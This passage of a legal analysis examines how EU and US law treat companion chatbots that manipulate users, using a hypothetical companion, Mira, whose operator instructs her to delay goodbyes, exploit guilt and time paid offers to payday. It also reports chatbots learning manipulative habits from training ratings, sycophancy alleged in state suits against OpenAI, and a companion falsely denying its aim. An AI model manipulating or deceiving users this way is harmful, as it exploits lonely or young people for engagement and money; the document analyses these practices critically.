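Lines (b) and (d) would probably both meet the condition about techniques. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting people's cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. Line (b) exploits curiosity and good manners, and would also be deceptive if Mira made up the unfinished topic. Line (d) exploits a circumstance, the arrival of the user's pay.

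Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it better ratings in training. The ban is broader in this respect than Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. The Commission exempts manipulation that is merely incidental, if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. An operator that rewarded its chatbot for every reply that kept users talking would struggle to show that the chatbot's manipulative goodbyes were incidental.

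### Whether the behaviour changes enough

To count as material distortion, a technique must be capable of leading people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and of substantially reducing their ability to make an informed one. A minor influence is not enough. The Commission follows consumer law in not requiring an authority to prove that anyone's behaviour actually changed. The authority would usually ask how an average person in the target group would react, but for highly personalised manipulation it may consider the particular individual instead. This matters for a companion like Mira, which has a note that this user will react to "I'll just sit here by myself, then", a line most people might ignore.

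The Commission says an informed decision includes knowing how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Mira's user does not know how either line may affect theirs, which helps the case against the operator. But the effect also has to be large enough. The longest average delay from the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied was about 80 seconds, and one delay of that length is a minor influence.

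Line (d) could lead the user to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. But they would know the product and the price, so an authority would have to show that the hidden timing had seriously impaired their decision.

### Whether the harm is significant

Most cases against ordinary companions would fail on the condition about harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the Commission, an authority should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. By these standards, a late bedtime or the price of a voice feature is not significant harm.

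The Commission notes, however, that psychological harm may accumulate over time without being obvious at first, and that addictive design can lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia. Its example of psychological harm is a companion app that imitates human speech and emotions and uses emotional cues to influence its users. Users become emotionally dependent on the app, which encourages addiction-like behaviour, and the possible consequences include suicidal behaviour.

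This example shows that the Commission had products like Mira in mind and how serious it expects the harm to be. A companion that regularly kept a depressed user awake and away from other people might come close to that level of harm. An authority would probably have to examine the whole product over months, including how the goodbyes, the guilt and the offers worked together, because no single line in the file causes enough harm on its own.

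In another of the Commission's examples, which resembles line (d), a chatbot's advertisements exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into financial decisions that harm them significantly. Buying one voice subscription would not qualify as such a decision. Mira's case would be much closer to the example if she used the same knowledge every payday until her user could no longer pay the rent.

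The operator's notes on the user could count against it. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed if the cause is events in their private life that the provider doesn't know about. Mira's operator would struggle to use that defence, because its file records that the user has been lonely since a divorce.

### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. An authority need not show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the ban is based on the assumption that such people are less able to protect themselves.

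The Commission explicitly excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b) because anybody can experience it, but adds that Article 5(1)(a) may still cover its exploitation. Article 5(1)(b) therefore does not protect Mira's user merely for being lonely after a divorce. Waiting for payday does not put someone in a specific economic situation either, though being deep in debt might.

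Children and people with mental disabilities would have a stronger case. The Commission describes children as particularly likely to become attached to AI systems, and gives the example of a game that uses AI to offer them personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they keep playing. Ani's levels and "streaks", which Common Sense Media's testers found on accounts representing teenagers, raise a similar concern. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, and the Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. In each case, an authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

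### Would telling the user make it lawful?

Disclosing a technique that meets every condition of Article 5 does not make it lawful, because the Act has no exception for disclosed techniques. The Commission explains that the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, and that chatbots may sometimes fall under it despite a notice that they are AI. On this point the Act is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues, who hold that an influence must be hidden to be manipulative.

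Disclosure can still affect whether the conditions are met. A user who learns that Mira's bedtime questions come from a standing instruction has more of the information needed to make an informed decision. The measures the Commission recommends to companies that want to avoid the ban include transparency about how the system works and controls for users. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but, in DLA Piper's summary, explains the system's objectives and how it works.

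An operator that wanted to rely on that distinction would have to tell users what its companion was set up to achieve. This is the closest the Act comes to making operators disclose a companion's purpose, but it is an incentive rather than a duty. The incentive is weak because the ban doesn't cover systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm anyway. Mira's operator could usually hide lines (b) and (d) without breaking Article 5 or Article 50.

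The European Commission reviewed the Act's lists of banned and high-risk systems in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Companions and mental support chatbots were a recurring concern in the 547 responses to its consultation. The Commission replied that the bans may already cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way, and that companions designed to recognise emotions may count as high-risk. It proposed no change, but promised to monitor companions closely.

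Consumer advocates are less confident. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which students and researchers at Sciences Po in Paris produced with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, included tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concluded that EU laws were promising but of limited practical use against manipulative designs that make people dependent. The two positions are compatible, since the Commission is speaking of the most harmful products and BEUC of a wider range of designs. Mira's file would probably do modest harm to most users, so it belongs in that wider range but not among the most harmful products.

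### Fines and enforcement

An operator that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 5, the limit is €35 million or 7%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for a missing AI notice and up to €140 million for prohibited manipulation.

For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. Someone running a companion site alone with revenue of €200,000 a year could be fined at most €6,000 under Article 50. Many companion apps come from small developers, who face far smaller fines than the headline figures suggest.

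National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The AI Office would probably supervise Ani, which runs on xAI's own models, while a national authority would supervise Mira if her operator used another company's model.

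Enforcement has barely begun. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, but the Commission wrote in May 2026 that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026. The Commission also wrote that member states were still designating their authorities. Any case against a companion under the Act would therefore be very recent.

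Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. Complaining about a breach of Article 50(1) is easy, because a user can see that the notice is missing and take a screenshot. A user complaining about line (d) would first have to discover that the offer was timed to their payday, and Article 50 gives them no way to find out.

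## When does silence about a companion's purpose deceive a consumer?

Consumer law fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves. It prohibits companies from misleading people about what they sell, whether by lying or by keeping quiet. But neither European nor American law makes companies reveal every commercial strategy behind a product. Silence generally becomes deceptive when it leaves ordinary users with a false belief that affects their decisions. Mira's operator would find its silence hardest to defend if it advertised her as "always on your side" while hiding how she delays goodbyes and times her offers.

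### What European law counts as misleading

The main European rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every EU country has written into its own law. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, these rules apply to any company that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, and cover its conduct before, during and after a sale. They therefore cover the bedtime messages Mira sends months after the user signed up, as well as her operator's advertising.

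A company commits a "misleading action" if it gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about matters such as a product's main characteristics or the company's motives. It commits a "misleading omission" if it leaves out or obscures material information, which is what the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Failing to make clear that a practice has a commercial purpose is also a misleading omission, unless the purpose is apparent from context.

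The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Buying, paying and cancelling all count. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice added decisions directly connected with these, such as entering a shop. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also includes decisions to keep using a service, such as by scrolling further through a feed. On that reading, Mira's user makes a transactional decision by staying to talk after saying goodnight, but the guidance does not bind courts.

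The average consumer is the same reasonably well-informed person as in the AI Act's exception for obvious AI. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. The directive's list of vulnerabilities (infirmity, age and credulity) does not include loneliness, but a companion operator that advertises to lonely people can expect a court to ask how an average lonely person would react. Under the 2021 guidance, the test for highly personalised practices can even be based on the one person targeted, such as Mira's user in line (d).

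### Is a retention strategy a main characteristic?

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires companies to describe a service's main characteristics clearly before someone subscribes online. The duty also covers most digital services provided in exchange for personal data instead of money. In its July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission writes that a companion app's AI functionality may be an essential characteristic that the operator must disclose before the contract. This applies even if the companion is obviously an AI.

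The guidelines mention only the AI functionality, but a similar argument could apply to line (b), Mira's instruction to raise an unfinished topic at every goodbye. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a product's main characteristics include its risks, its fitness for purpose and the results to be expected from using it. Mira's goodbye habit is part of the conversation her user is paying for and affects how the service works every night, whereas a supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till does not change the bread its customers came to buy.

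The operator would reply that not every characteristic is a "main" one. Television series end episodes on cliffhangers, and nobody expects a streaming service to list this among its main characteristics. Mira's subscription page could hardly describe every habit that influences how long people talk.

The experiments on goodbyes support both sides. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, needy replies made readers more inclined to quit the app, but the hook did not. Knowing that a companion begs people to stay might therefore change many decisions, while knowing about the hook might not. However, these readers saw only the reply, and nobody told them that an operator had ordered it for every goodbye, which is what Mira's operator hides.

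A single instruction like line (b) is probably not a main characteristic of the product. The case would be stronger against an operator that had built most of its product around delaying people. But an operator could not settle the matter by showing that the instruction was minor. Main characteristics are automatically material when a company invites someone to buy, but other information can also be material if consumers need it for their decision.

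Line (b) could also produce a misleading action. "You never told me what your sister said" suggests curiosity. If Mira adds "I'm only asking because I care", she misstates why the operator has her ask, and companies may not mislead consumers about their motives. The operator could argue that users understand a character's feelings as fiction. That defence is weaker when Mira asks about the user's real sister at bedtime than when she describes her own invented childhood.

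### What the Friday offer hides

Line (d), the offer of the paid voice feature after payday, raises the question of hidden commercial intent. Suppose Mira says, "I wish you could hear my voice", and mentions a few minutes later that this costs €10 a month. The remark sounds like affection until the price shows that this is a sale, and by then the user may already have decided to look at the offer. Under *Trento Sviluppo*, that earlier decision can count as a transactional decision, so revealing the price at the end may not be enough.

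The operator would still be hiding its reason for choosing Friday. EU law requires companies to tell online customers if they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but this rule does not apply to Mira's operator, which charges everyone the same price and personalises only the timing. A court would have to decide whether the average consumer needs to know about the timing. One reason to say no is that shops have long timed sales to paydays without explaining why.

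The shops, however, do not know which customer is lonely. The directive also bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", in which a company exploits a position of power to pressure consumers and significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a company that learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements. Using line (d) alone is milder, because having money does not impair a user's judgement. Mira would come much closer to undue influence if it used line (c), the note on loneliness and guilt, to make the user feel bad about refusing.

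The directive therefore covers both lines in principle, but a consumer authority would have to prove its case on each. For line (b), it would have to show that the instruction was material and that staying in a chat was a transactional decision. For line (d), the purchase is plainly a transactional decision, so the dispute would be about whether the hidden timing or the friendly tone misled anyone.

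### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU and add new rules for digital products. When EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the next day, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position. The new rules would apply only twelve months after the regulation enters into force, so companions will remain under the directive for some time.

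For line (b), one useful change is the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, treat this as consolidating how the existing directive has come to be interpreted. An authority would no longer have to argue about whether a delayed goodbye matters to consumer law at all.

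Article 10 would prohibit companies from operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has a similarly worded rule, but only for online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover every company with an online interface. It would come with a blacklist of ten practices that are always unfair. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Mira does something like the latter every night, but it is unclear whether saying goodbye counts as such a decision, or whether a sentence in a chat counts as part of an interface.

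Article 17 is more relevant to companions because it recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, "streaks" of daily use and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The day before publication, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, described a leaked draft covering AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong conversations. If the published version kept that wording, it would describe Mira well.

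Companies would mostly have to give users a way to turn such features off. According to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the duty would cover features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. An operator could therefore be responsible for a behavior that its chatbot learned in training. Users would also learn most of line (b) from an off switch labeled "Let Mira bring up new topics when I say goodnight", but nothing from one labeled "Enhanced conversation".

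Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights organisation EDRi, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to turn these features on themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use the off switch as a defence. If Mira's goodbye habit is manipulative under Article 10, an off switch buried in the settings should not make it lawful, but the proposal does not make clear how the two articles interact. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, an earlier paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, urged the Commission to address the business incentives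 themselves, arguing that companies which fund AI through advertising have reason to make users emotionally dependent.

The proposal would do less about line (d). It would ban profile-based advertising that targets minors or uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, but a payday is not in that category. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but that the article on advertising omits it. The rule on personalised prices would not help either, because Mira's price stays the same.

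Experts disagree about what the new definition of vulnerability would mean for someone like Mira's user. The definition adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. In a critical passage headed "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", Domínguez de Olazábal argues that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A recent divorce might be grave enough to count, but ordinary loneliness may well not be, although it is the more common reason for talking to a companion every night.

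The proposal also moves towards treating addictive design as its own legal category. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that no EU legislative text had used the term in its operative provisions before this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect minors.

### The American test for deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, so a practice can violate the ban under one test but not the other.

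Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead people who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material. A point is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do with the product. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, much as European courts do.

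Leaving out a fact that people would have liked to know is not always deceptive. The FTC asks whether the fact was needed to keep the overall impression from being misleading. It explained this distinction in its 1984 decision on International Harvester, a manufacturer of farm machinery.

The FTC decided that International Harvester had not deceived farmers by failing to warn them adequately about a danger in its petrol tractors. On rare occasions, the tractors could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the tank. The company had known this for years, and some farmers suffered severe burns. The FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that misleads without the missing fact, as when a car advertisement mentions "one careful owner" but leaves out a later, careless one. Silence can also mislead if the sale itself implies something, since people assume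 that a tractor is reasonably fit for farm work. A pure omission concerns a subject on which the seller has said and implied nothing.

The FTC treated the missing warning as a pure omission because accidents were so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. It did not want to call every pure omission deceptive, since buyers can have more mistaken beliefs than any seller could correct. Instead, it found the silence unfair because the injuries were serious, farmers could not avoid a danger they knew nothing about, and a warning would have been cheap.

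### Does Mira's silence imply anything?

A concealed plan is hard to classify under this scheme. The FTC could treat the operator's silence about line (b) as a pure omission, since the operator never promised that Mira would let people go to bed. Offering a companion implies that it is fit for companionship, but a companion that delays its user by a minute or two is still fit for that purpose.

The tractor case differs in an important way, however, because International Harvester said nothing about the fuel tank, whereas Mira asks about the sister while the operator hides its reason for the question. Her question suggests that someone, or at least something, wants to know the answer. A farmer may never have thought about hot fuel, but Mira's user has a particular belief about why she asked, and the operator's instruction helped create it. That makes line (b) look more like a half-truth.

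The operator's best answer is that reasonable users know software has no curiosity, but a user who knows this can still assume that Mira asks because the subject came up earlier, and so be wrong about the operator's purpose. The FTC would also have to show that the purpose was material. This is uncertain, as it is in Europe, because people might not choose differently if they learned about a hook that looks harmless.

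Line (d) is probably a pure omission if Mira only describes the voice feature and its price, because advertisers do not usually have to explain why someone sees an offer on a particular day. It would be more than an omission if Mira hid the real reason for the timing behind a false one, such as "I only just thought of it" or "I've been saving this for tonight". The FTC has also long objected to advertisements that look like something else, and set out its approach in a 2015 policy statement. An offer that a user takes for a friend's spontaneous remark could raise the same problem.

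### "Always on your side"

A marketing claim can turn the operator's silence into a half-truth. Replika has advertised its companion as "Always on your side", which sounds like a promise of loyalty. If Mira's operator used the same words, a user could reasonably conclude that she had no instructions to keep them up late or sell to them when they had money to spare. The operator would then have to disclose those instructions to keep the claim from being misleading.

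The operator would call the slogan puffery, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that the FTC generally does not pursue because nobody relies on it. Americans have heard for decades that the insurance company Nationwide "is on your side", and few take this to mean that it will never dispute a claim. But the same phrase is easier to take literally when it comes from a companion that the user has confided in about a divorce, particularly if the companion repeats it during a difficult conversation.

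The table shows how the FTC's test for deception would probably apply to Mira, depending on what her users have been told.

| What users have been told | Silence about line (b), the goodbye | Silence about line (d), the payday offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whose interests Mira serves | Disputed, because her question implies a reason | Probably a pure omission |
| "Always on your side" | A half-truth, unless the slogan is puffery | A half-truth, with a stronger case because the user may lose money |
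| "Mira will never try to keep you here or sell you anything" | A false claim | A false claim |
| A clear notice about goodbyes and the timing of offers | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

The false claim in the third row could come from Mira herself. If the user asks, "Are you trying to keep me here?" and she answers, "Never", the operator could argue that the model made this up and nobody approved it. That would not be a complete defence, because deception does not require intent. An operator that gives its companion line (b) also has good reason to expect the question.

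### When silence is unfair

Under a 1994 amendment to the FTC's governing statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test does not depend on what anyone said, so giving notice would not automatically make such a practice lawful.

The injury requirement is the main obstacle for line (b). In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it was usually concerned with harm to money, health or safety, and that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. As with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an extra minute of chatting at bedtime would not be enough, but serious damage to someone's health could be.

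Line (d) fits the test somewhat better because it costs people money, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. For example, if a hypothetical operator has 500,000 users, and timing an offer for payday persuades 2% of them to buy a $10 voice feature they would otherwise have declined, those 10,000 users would lose $100,000 in total. The operator would answer that they got the feature for their money and could have avoided the purchase by saying no.

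The interesting question is whether the user could reasonably have avoided the harm. The farmers in the International Harvester case could not protect themselves from a danger they didn't know about. Mira's user can't see the calculation behind the offer, but they can see the offer and its price, so they know they are being sold something and can refuse. Refusing would be much harder if Mira responded with the guilt described in line (c). As with the tractors, a warning would cost the operator very little, and keeping the payday calculation secret has no obvious benefit to users.

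### The Replika complaint and the FTC's orders

In January 2025, three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its operator used misleading marketing to attract vulnerable people and designed the companion to make them emotionally dependent. They also alleged that Replika brought up paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. If this last allegation is true, it is a real example of a practice similar to line (d), with the user's mood in place of their payday. The FTC does not have to act on such a request or explain why it has not.

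In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Replika's operator was not among them. The FTC used a power that allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they tell users and parents about the product and its possible harms.

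The answers could show whether any of these companies has instructions like Mira's, since the FTC can demand internal documents that users never see. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet, and such studies can take years. A similar one on social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster, though against a general assistant rather than a dedicated companion. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). California and Oregon sued in November. California's suit alleges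 deceptive safety claims and dangerous AI models (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), while Oregon's concerns children's safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

The states' eight October complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to how OpenAI collected children's data. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share large identical passages.

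These complaints do address engagement design. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models (their tendency to flatter and agree with users) and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the theory as an abuse of trust, in which OpenAI allegedly designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and then exploited that trust.

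This comes close to a claim about a concealed plan, but it only supports the states' main claim, which is that OpenAI said false things about safety. That is easier to prove than a duty to reveal how the company keeps people talking. A court could rule for the states without deciding whether silence about engagement design is deceptive.

OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and points to its parental controls and break reminders. It concedes that no system can be perfect, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. None of the allegations has been proven, and the cases are still at an early stage.

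Some state consumer protection laws deal with silence more directly than the FTC's test does. Arizona's and Iowa's, for example, prohibit concealing or omitting a material fact with the intention that others rely on the concealment. Under wording like this, a state could challenge line (b) or (d) without finding a half-truth in Mira's advertising. It would have to show that the hidden fact was material and that the operator wanted users to act without knowing it. Mira's file would be good evidence of that, and a state that sues can ask the court to order the operator to hand it over.

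## What do laws written for companion chatbots require?

Several American states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. In New York, California, Washington and Oregon, operators must, at least in some circumstances, tell users that a companion is an AI, and they must have a plan for users who mention suicide. The newer laws also ban certain strategies with children, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. None of the four states requires operators to tell adults what a companion is set up to achieve with them, so Mira's operator could hide nearly all of her file from an adult.

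### The four laws side by side

New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the three West Coast laws clause by clause.

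| | New York | California (SB 243) | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | AI designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI that responds like a human, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship | AI that responds like a human and can sustain a relationship | Almost the same as New York |
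| AI notice for all users | At the start, but no more than once a day, then every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, then every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Extra rules for minors | None | AI notice, break reminder every three hours, limits on sexual content | Hourly AI notice, limits on sexual content and manipulative techniques | AI notice, break reminder every three hours, limits on sexual content, romance and manipulative techniques |
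| What the operator must publish | Nothing | Its suicide protocol | Its suicide protocol and yearly number of crisis referrals | Its suicide protocol and yearly number of crisis referrals |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general and injured users, under general consumer law | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

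California and New York have since passed stricter laws for children. California also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, to report their crisis referrals to a state office every year.

Summaries disagree about whether Washington's law provides statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that users can claim even if they lost less. Gluck's overview says it does, but the provisions in Gluck's own table that give users this right are from California and Oregon. *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, by the law firm Miller Nash, confirms the $1,000 in Oregon, and LexBlog confirms that Washington's law sets no such sum.

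The definitions also determine which products the laws cover. California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they can do, so a general assistant may count even if nobody built it for companionship, as Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026). New York and Oregon cover only chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue. Mira does all three, but her operator could probably take her outside both laws by removing her memory.

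### Memory makes Mira a companion, but users need not see it

The definitions in New York's and Oregon's laws refer to a system that retains information to personalise the interaction and "facilitate ongoing engagement". Mira's operator could use line (c), the note about loneliness and guilt, for the same purposes.

Neither New York nor Oregon uses this insight to give users access. New York's Article 47 requires only a crisis protocol and an AI notice. Gluck's comparison lists no duty in Oregon to show users what a companion remembers about them. Oregon's annual report covers crisis referrals and must leave out any information that identifies a person, so Mira's user could not find line (c) there either.

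New York's definition also covers software that detects emotions in typed text, which the EU's emotion recognition rule leaves out. But New York doesn't require a notice about any kind of emotion detection.

### What the laws do for an adult

An adult who talks to Mira for forty minutes every evening would see one AI notice a day in New York and never reach the three-hour reminder. In California and Oregon, the operator could argue that it owes this user no notice, because a reasonable person who installed a companion app would know that Mira is software. Washington requires the notice even if a reasonable person would know this.

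Lines (b), (c) and (d) could stay hidden from an adult in all four states. The only line any of these laws might affect is (a), Mira's fictional secret, which is the most innocent of the four. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or producing other output that conflicts with the AI notice. A secret from Mira's human childhood arguably conflicts with that notice. A court might well accept obvious fiction, but the law has no explicit exception for it.

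The Washington Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of the state's companion chatbot law, recognised that personalised conversations with companions may influence "user beliefs, feelings, and behaviors" in general, and described the risk as greater for minors. The law, however, restricts manipulative techniques only for minors.

### Which techniques Washington and Oregon ban for minors

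Washington's rules apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor, or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the child to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
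- imitating a romantic partner
- acting distressed, lonely, guilty or abandoned when the child wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or reliance on the chatbot alone for emotional support
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
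- asking for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going

Several of these techniques resemble what chatbots on the market do. Noé Campo's "I miss you" email would be hard to defend under the first example if the site sent it to a child. The chatbot Ani plays a romantic partner.

Oregon's rules apply more readily, because the operator need only have reason to believe a user is a minor, but they list fewer engagement techniques. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent three things: variable rewards or affirmations that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement, attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when a child wants to leave, and false statements about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data. Oregon separately restricts statements that would make a child think the companion is a person, including claims of sentience, simulated emotional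 dependence and romantic interest.

The rule about false statements applies even when a child asks the companion directly, but it doesn't mention the companion's purpose. If Mira denied trying to keep a child in the chat, her denial would be a false statement about her operator's aim, which isn't clearly part of her identity or capabilities.

Oregon's rule about goodbyes has a larger gap. It covers "Please don't leave, I need you!", but probably not "I want to say one more thing", because that hook doesn't appeal to guilt. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, it kept people in the conversation longest.

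Washington's law is more likely to cover the hook. The eight techniques it lists are only examples, and one is statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". Line (b) would be useful evidence of design because it is a written instruction. If Mira had learned the habit in training, the state would find it harder to show that anyone designed her to discourage breaks.

### California's second law

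In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a much longer law, known as Adam's Law. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the full text in *SB 1119* (2026). From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship.

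California's old rules for minors appear to end on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin. In those six months, the state would still require a suicide protocol and a notice for users who might otherwise be misled, but not regular break reminders.

Adam's Law also restricts a companion's memory. By default, the operator must keep the companion from using earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can turn this memory on. For users aged 16 and 17, the operator may leave memory on with effective safeguards. The law exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

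An operator may not use a child's personal information to target advertising at them in a chat. It may generally use that information only to provide what the child requested, keep the service safe or comply with the law. These limits apply even if a parent has turned memory on. A parent who lets Mira remember a child's school friends has not also agreed to let her operator use the note "responds to guilt" to sell a subscription.

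The law requires some disclosure about safety rather than strategy. Operators must publish a general description of how they prevent harm to children. They must also give independent auditors access to the documents they need, which could include a file like Mira's. The auditors' full reports stay confidential, and the public gets only a summary. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

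Families can sue over some violations, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A child who bought a $10 voice feature could not sue over the money. Public prosecutors could still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

### New York's second law

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is a broader ban that prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors in almost any AI chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a human character, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the child. It also may not flatter the child, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings.

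A companion like Mira could hardly be offered to children under these rules. Hochul said minors would no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The law also bars a chatbot from using information about a child's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned the information more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The law prohibits only the use of this information, though Hochul described the rule as a ban on keeping sensitive information. Mira's operator could apparently keep line (c) in a child's file as long as the chatbot never used it.

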